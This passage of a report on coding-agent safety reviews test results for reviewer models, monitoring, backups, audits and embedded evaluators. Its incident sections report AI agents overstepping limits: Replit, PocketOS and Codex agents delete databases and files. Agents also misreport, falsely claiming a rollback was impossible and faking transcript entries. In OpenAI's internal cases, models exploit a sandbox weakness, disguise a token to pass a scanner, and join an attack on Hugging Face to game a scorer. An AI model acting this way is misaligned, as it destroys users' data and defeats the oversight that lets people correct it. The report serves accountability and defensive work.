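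Part of the loss, possibly as much as 7.9 points, was unavoidable because seven of the tasks required something the strictest policy forbids. The researchers also found that two of the automatic graders had rejected valid solutions, so the reported losses are slightly too high.

For the two models with published results at each step, removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in completed tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without those rights, then to 53.9% when network and file limits were added. Grok 4.5 in its own harness fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9%. If other models behave similarly, a team that already runs its agents without administrator rights could add a network allowlist and file limits with little further loss in completed tasks. However, adding those limits raised the cost of running Grok by half.

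The agents discovered the restrictions only when an action failed. They seldom gave up early. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, so a company that tightens its limits should watch for rising bills and check the finished work. Telling the agent about the limits at the start might avoid some of the wasted effort, but the experiment didn't test that.

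### Why the results differ

The tests of auto mode used different cases and counted different things as failures:

| Test | Cases | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real overeager actions | The reviewer allowed the action | 17% |
| Apollo Research, after repairs | Invented attacks inserted into real sessions | The reviewer allowed the attack | 7% |
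| Trajectory Labs | 72 prompt-injection scenarios | The agent completed a harmful action | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues | 128 ambiguous requests | An unauthorized action went ahead, reviewed or not | 81% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Actions that a task didn't need | The reviewer allowed the action, weighted by harm | 30% |

How a team collects its cases has a large effect on the miss rate it finds. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that somebody had noticed. Apollo looked for attacks that would get past the reviewer, and Ji and colleagues wrote requests at the edge of what the user had authorized. Anyone who tests only cases near that edge will find a high miss rate, even if such cases are rare in practice. None of the teams measured how often such cases occur.

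Malicious and ambiguous requests also test different abilities. An attack often has a visible sign, such as private data going to an unfamiliar address, which the reviewer can recognize with little knowledge of the project. With an ambiguous request, the reviewer has to know which of several similar objects the user meant, and auto mode's reviewer doesn't see the tool output that might identify it. A low miss rate on attacks therefore gives little assurance to a team whose engineers give short instructions about shared systems. The stress test is more relevant to that team, while the injection tests are more relevant to a team whose agent reads a lot of outside web pages.

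The failure rate also depends on whether it includes actions that never reach the reviewer, which matters even more for Codex than for Claude Code. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Auto-review out of their Caper comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside Codex's default sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't apply. To compare the reviewers directly, they would have had to change Codex's sandbox policy, and they would no longer have been testing the product as OpenAI ships it. Partly for that reason, outsiders have published much less about Auto-review than about auto mode. Of the tests in the table, only Trajectory Labs' test produced a figure for Auto-review, and Anthropic paid for that test.

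Vendor claims are harder to check when the product is closed. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of protection in 40 coding agents. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the protection existed in 205 and was absent in 83, but they couldn't settle the other 112. Unresolved cases were more common among closed products. About half of the protections they confirmed were off until the user enabled them. For Claude Code, they relied partly on an unofficial copy of the source code. Researchers who test auto mode have to run the whole product, so they can't always tell whether the model, the harness or the reviewer prevented the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI could make these tests more informative by letting researchers send an action and its context directly to the reviewer and receive its decision and version.

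## Noticing failures and undoing damage

Some harmful actions will get past any combination of sandbox, approval prompts and reviewer model. The damage then depends on how soon somebody notices and whether an intact copy of the lost work exists.

### Keeping a record of each action

Users can't rely on an agent to report damage it has caused. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results.

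A log that the harness writes doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. For each tool call, the log should hold the user's request, the action, the verdict, who or what gave it, and the result. Codex can export most of this. According to OpenAI, its logs cover the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and the connections the network proxy allowed or refused. Codex sends them in OpenTelemetry, an open format for monitoring data, so a company can keep them on a server that the agent can't reach. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform.

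At OpenAI, when security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent reads the logs first. It separates expected behavior and harmless mistakes from activity that needs attention, and the security team then reviews its analysis. If another company copies this arrangement, any hostile text in tool results would also reach the agent reading the logs.

In Claude Code, a hook can log auto mode's refusals, and Claude Cowork provides event logs after a session. A log of refusals isn't enough to find every failure, because a harmful action that the reviewer missed is recorded as an approval.

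### Alerts on repeated refusals

Repeated refusals can mean that an agent is trying to get past a limit. When auto mode launched, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 500 harmless reviewed actions would produce about two refusals, so ten would be worth investigating. A few refusals in a row are weaker evidence, because an agent whose harmless action is blocked often tries something similar, which may also be blocked. Alerts matter most for scripted runs, which no longer stop after repeated refusals.

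These alerts don't help when no check refuses anything. A company can also set alerts on effects, such as the sudden deletion of thousands of files, but an agent can finish the damage before anyone reads the alert. In one case described below, Claude Code took 103 seconds to delete 48,218 files that it should have kept.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 31% described an easy recovery and 29% described one that took substantial effort. The other 40% described permanent harm, either total (23%) or partial (17%).

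Many developers rely on Git to recover lost work, but a local Git history sits inside the project folder, where an agent can delete it too. Git also leaves out uncommitted work and files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large data files. A copy on a shared server is safer, unless the agent has credentials that let it delete that copy. A backup therefore needs to be stored separately and protected by credentials the agent doesn't have. It also needs to be recent, because restoring it won't recover work done after it was made.

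A service can add protection by waiting a day or two after a delete request before erasing the data. This works even when the agent has valid credentials, provided that they don't also let it cancel the delay. It fails if nobody notices the deletion in time. In 10% of the reports that covered detection, users discovered the harm only later, and in another 8% the affected user never noticed it.

### Holding changes until a person commits them

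Restoring a backup also discards any good work done since the backup was made. YoloFS, the research file system that Zhong and colleagues built, avoids this by keeping the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them.

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and shows it to the agent. When a command deletes a file, the file disappears only from the agent's view. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the disk or discards them, neither of which the agent can do.

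Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS controls sensitive reads in advance. By default, when a command tries to read a file in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. The user's answer can become a lasting rule that applies whichever program tries to open the file, which avoids the gaps in rules that match command text.

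Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. They also ran 112 simple file tasks to see whether YoloFS got in the way:

| Agent | Tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Prompts per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8, left it for the user's review in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
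| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked to run the command outside its sandbox | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's prompts showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user could easily have approved the damage.

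In the three tasks that Claude Code left for review, it had detected the changes but treated them as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code treated as normal. Only a person could catch such a case, and the experiment didn't test whether people would, because software answered all the prompts. Users who click through permission prompts may also commit a long list of changes without reading it, although a list of files is more concrete than a series of commands. The prompt counts in the table don't include this final review.

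The agent's own corrections are less dependable than 8 out of 11 suggests. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 94%, and the projects had no more than 41 lines of code. YoloFS also did worse in the later Caper tests, which used a different model.

Speed is not a serious obstacle for YoloFS. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, it added 3.5 seconds, which it spent committing more than 100,000 files. The larger limitation is that it runs only on Linux and covers only files. It can't hold back a command to an outside database or a message the agent has sent, so the outside service has to provide its own way to undo them.

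### Replit and the production database

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts applications. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was several days into a trial when the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, and nothing separated the agent's development work from the live data.

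Lemkin made the failure public in posts that LatestLY reproduced. He wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback then worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers the whole development environment, including the user's own edits, so even a successful rollback can erase some good work.

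Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Separating the databases was probably the most useful change, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

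### PocketOS and a forgotten token

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, in nine seconds.

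The agent violated both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules against destructive actions. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor's sandbox was on or whether an approval prompt appeared. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed far more than that purpose required. Railway's programming interface also deleted the volume, along with its ordinary backups, without requiring confirmation. The agent later wrote a list of the rules it had broken, which drew much of the publicity. But a model writes such an explanation after the event, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted.

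PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that some of PocketOS's customers had people arriving to collect cars but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these customers reconstruct reservations from payment records and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

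Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one project or environment already existed but accepts that the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, which Crane's post didn't mention.

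Before the incident, Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. The dashboard also let users review staged changes before deploying them, but the agent bypassed that step by using the API. An undo feature protects a company only if it covers every interface that the agent's credentials let it use.

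### Codex in full access mode

In July 2026, several Codex users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. One developer said he had lost his production database, and the investor Matt Shumer said he had lost almost everything on his Mac, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026).

OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to redirect the setting that identifies the user's home folder to a temporary location, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Codex's usual sandbox would have protected everything outside the project and temporary folders. The explanation doesn't obviously account for the lost production database,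 and "most commonly" allows for other causes.

Before these reports, OpenAI had already disclosed in the model's system card, a document on how it behaved in tests, that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. After the deletions, OpenAI said it would steer users toward safer modes, add safeguards and publish a post-mortem. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also warned that instructions telling the model to be especially persistent make this kind of behavior worse.

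### Claude Code and the linked folders

A report from early October 2026 shows how a local backup can fail. A developer had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analyzed stock-options data, working on copies to protect the original files. The first ten went well. The last required the agent to clear and rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent followed the links and deleted the live files behind them, along with the stored contents of the Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore their contents.

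The developer's instruction to leave the originals alone was the only protection the reports clearly describe. There was probably no sandbox, since Claude Code has none on Windows unless it runs inside WSL2. The developer learned of the failure quickly because the agent stopped and said it had broken something. Many Reddit replies criticized the developer for having no remote copy, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) also stresses the difference between a local Git history and an independent backup. The story rests on one user's Reddit post, which is no longer online. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

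### Incidents inside the vendors

Vendors also learn from failures during internal use, where they can read all the logs and decide what to publish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During a test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results in a public pull request. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already copied the method.

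In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it disguised the token to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a reviewer that judges one action at a time might have allowed them all.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be evading a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity.

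OpenAI gives no counts, and its severity judgments are questionable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks, but that report covers only this deployment. In the same month, OpenAI models in a security test with reduced safeguards broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

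In an internal case from GPT-5.6's testing, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, possibly along with unsaved work. A check on the exact target should catch this sort of substitution.

Anthropic has published three internal cases in which, it says, auto mode stopped the agent in time:

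- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of containers running a job, and queued deletions that would have ended training work on hundreds of GPUs.
- When a user asked for read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

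Only Anthropic can confirm these cases, but they are believable because they resemble the overeager actions in its earlier incident log. They show the kind of damage a reviewer can prevent. They don't show how often the reviewer succeeds, because Anthropic published no list of the harmful actions that auto mode let through at the company in the same period.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports are most useful for finding ways an agent can fail. The PocketOS case gives any company a reason to search its files for forgotten tokens, even if such a deletion happens only once in a million sessions. The reports can't show how common a failure is, because nobody counts the sessions that went well.

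The reports also don't support a ranking of products. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but the difference could reflect the number of users or how openly each vendor handles complaints. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub's public issue pages. People are also more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so permanent loss probably occurs in less than 40% of all failures. Silent failures are underrepresented because users can't report what they haven't noticed.

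Public incident databases inherit these problems. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The summary makes the case easy to find but doesn't independently confirm it.

A company that logs every tool call can calculate how often its agent takes damaging actions. If it finds 2 among 50,000 actions, the rate is 1 in 25,000, though with only two cases the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The count will also miss undiscovered damage, so the company should compare a sample of the logs with the files and systems the agent actually changed.

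## Getting outside verification through audits, standards and law

A company can learn from its own logs what an agent did, but not how the vendor tests its reviewer model or what the vendor found when something went wrong. For that it needs external verification, which is any check of a vendor's safety claims by an outside party. The weakest form is reading the code a vendor publishes, and the strongest is an audit the vendor can't refuse. Stronger forms don't necessarily reveal more about the product. The deepest reviews under way in late 2026 examine how Anthropic and OpenAI train and monitor their models, but barely cover the sandboxes and reviewer models that customers use.

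| Form | What the examiner checks | Access | Who receives the findings | Does it cover a shipped agent's safety layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | Whatever the reader chooses | The code, but not the models on the vendor's servers | The reader | Yes, for the parts the vendor published |
| SOC 2 report | The company's security controls | Documents, staff and samples of records | The vendor, and customers who agree to keep it confidential | Indirectly at best |
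| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI risk | Documents, staff and samples of records | The vendor; customers usually see only the certificate | No, only company procedures |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent and the controls around it | The running agent, plus documents | The vendor; customers see the certificate and can ask for more | Yes, as configured for the test |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, training and internal monitoring | Internal systems, within negotiated limits | The vendor, and the public after redactions | Rarely so far |
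| Incident investigation | One failure | Records that the vendor supplies | The vendor, and the public after redactions | Only if those layers played a part |
| Legal audit or inquiry | Whatever the law specifies | Set by law | Usually a regulator | Depends on the law |

### Published code

OpenAI publishes the code for Codex, including Auto-review's default policy, and Anthropic publishes the code for Claude Code's sandbox. A buyer's engineers can check, for example, which files the sandbox protects, and they don't need the vendor's permission or an examiner the vendor chose. They do need to confirm that they are reading the same version their developers run.

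Code reveals much less about a reviewer model. Auto-review's policy lists what the model should block, but only testing can show how often it does. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, where nobody outside the company can inspect it.

### Security certificates

Large customers often ask a software vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is stronger evidence because it also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

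A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that engineers needed a colleague's approval to change the reviewer model's rules, but wouldn't normally measure how many dangerous actions the model lets through. The vendor also defines which systems the report covers, so a buyer should check that the description includes the agent and not just the company's older products. The report also lists the controls that customers are expected to run themselves, and for an agent these may include the settings that matter most.

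ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is specific to AI, but it covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments a company uses to run its AI work. Anthropic says it is certified to the standard. Before granting a certificate, a certification body reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. It does smaller checks each year and a full one every three years.

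Such a certificate is some evidence that a company has assigned responsibility for risks and reviews them regularly. It sets no maximum miss rate, so two vendors could both hold it even if one's reviewer missed 5% of dangerous actions and the other's missed 50%.

### Standards for agents

The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to what a buyer of agents wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insurance for agents, publishes it. The requirements cover security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent itself. A certificate lasts a year, but the vendor has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

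Quarterly tests suit a product that changes every few weeks better than an annual audit does. Even so, the certificate applies to the agent as the testers configured it. A buyer considering a coding agent should ask whether the testers had the sandbox and reviewer model on, how many cases they tried and how many harmful actions got through. Without those numbers, the buyer can learn from the certificate that the agent met a threshold, but not how it compares with a rival that also met it.

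The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance but doesn't certify agents. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, adapted from the catalog that federal agencies already use, with separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents that work together. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on threats to agents and how to measure agents' security. A buyer can use this work as a checklist or write parts of it into a contract, but a vendor can claim to "follow NIST guidance" without anyone else having checked.

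### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research, which had tested auto mode from outside, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, so they can't see dangers that arise while the company is training a model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model.

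Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

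Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, which limits an evaluator to a narrow question and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. "Anthropic has embedded evaluators" can therefore describe very different arrangements, and readers need to look up the terms for the particular evaluator to know which one applies.

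Three weeks later, METR published a report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR described the redacted evidence in general terms, so readers know what kind of information is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it. The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so customers learned nothing from it about auto mode's miss rate.

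OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The published terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
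| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorized | Redactions of confidential information; no use of staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the content or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redactions of non-public information; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

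Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how the conditions limit its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't easily verify that OpenAI is keeping this promise, because it can't read what OpenAI withholds.

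In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It will also send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see evidence the public can't.

Critics say the program falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds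 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms don't give them the access an employee has.

An approved list matters more if staff are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them claimed that OpenAI's staff are now afraid to talk to outsiders, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an evaluator who hears only from people the company selected is less likely to learn about problems the company hasn't noticed or would prefer not to discuss.

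ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes four assignments at OpenAI, none of which tests Codex as customers run it. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. This test is the closest to review by a second model, though OpenAI says the first assessments focus on safeguards during training and internal use.

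Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute each one and publish the result. This method would also suit a product's safety layers. A vendor might claim, for example, that its reviewer model misses no more than 10% of overeager actions when the agent runs with default settings. An evaluator with access to the reviewer and a large set of unseen cases could test that claim in days.

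### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An investigation after an incident can reveal more than an embedded assessment, even when its scope is narrower, because the investigators know what they are looking for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

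These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The work counts as commissioned under the definitions used here because OpenAI invited it, although METR accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' sessions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the agents' message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also had more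 than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or experiment on the unreleased model that had driven about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the agents' later intrusion into its own infrastructure. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, no further redaction was important to its conclusions.

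OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day. It runs to 37 pages, and the METR and Redwood analysis to 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could have reported anything the investigators found, but readers would have had to trust that it hadn't selected only the convenient records. The investigators could check for such selection, and did so by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the session that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

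They could also offer an outside interpretation of the agents' motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. OpenAI's report contains almost no quotes from the agents' reasoning, so its readers can't judge the motive themselves.

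Agents had also worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, all of them small experiments as far as METR could tell. A log can therefore be wrong if the agent can influence how its actions are recorded. This is a reason to also record effects, such as network traffic, at a point the agent can't reach.

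OpenAI's report covers things the investigators didn't examine, including why its safeguards failed and how it plans to prevent another attack. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged as an adviser, helped validate the key findings. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and its assignment didn't include the planned fixes. The investigators' 91-page report is good evidence of what the agents did in the period it covers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

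METR acknowledges that the investigation had weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code in terms that hid how malicious it was. METR found no case of the model lying but isn't confident that it would have caught one.

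METR also admits it worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from asking for help after the next incident. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces the same conflict, which legal powers to investigate would remove.

The Decoder reports that a complete investigation, as METR sees it, would also include tracing the misbehavior to particular training runs and checking whether the planned countermeasures address the cause. That could take weeks or months, rather than six days.

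The case offers Codex customers little evidence about Auto-review, because most of the agents ran an unreleased model and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. But the agents communicated through an internal store of software packages that they needed for their work and that didn't keep its users' activity separate. Companies that run many agents often give them a shared service like this, so they should check whether one agent can see or change what another leaves there.

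### Commitments and laws as of December 2026

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, whose signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, is the broadest commitment to outside checks. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC notes that it leaves open how to pay evaluators, how much access they get and whom they report to. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies the accord, and he points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. A company could probably meet the accord's wording with a narrow review of its procedures.

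Illinois SB 315 calls for annual audits starting in 2028, so anyone choosing an agent now will have to wait more than a year for results. How useful the audits are to buyers will depend on what the auditors test. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan is examining company procedures, much as an ISO auditor does. To find out how well a product's sandbox and reviewer model work, auditors would have to try to get dangerous actions past them.

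Two California bills concern who reviews AI systems and their developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would set rules for their conduct. Neither original text would require a vendor to have its agent tested. A register could help buyers find an auditor and check for complaints, but it wouldn't determine what the audit covers.

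The European Commission has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The vendor can't choose who examines its model or redact the findings before the Commission reads them.

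Those powers apply to models, however, and an agent is a model plus a harness. The Commission might examine a sandbox or reviewer model if a company relied on it to control a serious risk from the main model, but a buyer can't order such an inspection and may never see the results. A buyer can ask the vendor whether the Commission has requested changes that affect the product.

Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal records that no embedded evaluator was allowed to publish, although a court may keep some sealed.

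### What an audit can miss

A vendor can change the reviewer model on its servers the day after an audit ends, and customers may not be able to tell. A large customer could ask for a contract that requires notice of changes to the reviewer model, its rules or the sandbox's defaults. The vendor could also log a version number with every decision, and the auditor could keep a secret set of test cases and rerun them after each change.

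Customers change the product's configuration too. An auditor will usually test the default settings or the vendor's recommended configuration, so the audited miss rate won't apply to commands that skip the reviewer under a customer's own allow rules. A company that wants an audit to apply to its own setup should lock the important settings centrally and have a tester use the same configuration file. It should repeat the test when it adds a domain to the allowlist or connects the agent to a new service.

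Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because companies often have good reason to protect the evidence that matters most. Details of a model's design and training can be necessary for judging its risks and also valuable to a competitor. According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. For safety layers, a list of attacks that get past the reviewing model is also useful to attackers until the vendor fixes the problem.

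Security researchers commonly give the vendor time to make repairs before publishing their findings. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors ask for such a period, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay needs a fixed end, or the vendor can postpone an embarrassing finding indefinitely. If details must stay secret for longer, a regulator or large customer can ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. The figures most useful to a buyer seldom need that protection, because a vendor can publish the number of cases, the miss rate, the false-block rate and the version tested without disclosing how any attack worked.

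## Checking the incentives of the firms that check

Buyers who read a published error rate also have to consider who produced it. The vendor makes its money from the agent and often pays the outside tester, so both may gain from a favorable result.

### What the vendor gains and what it risks

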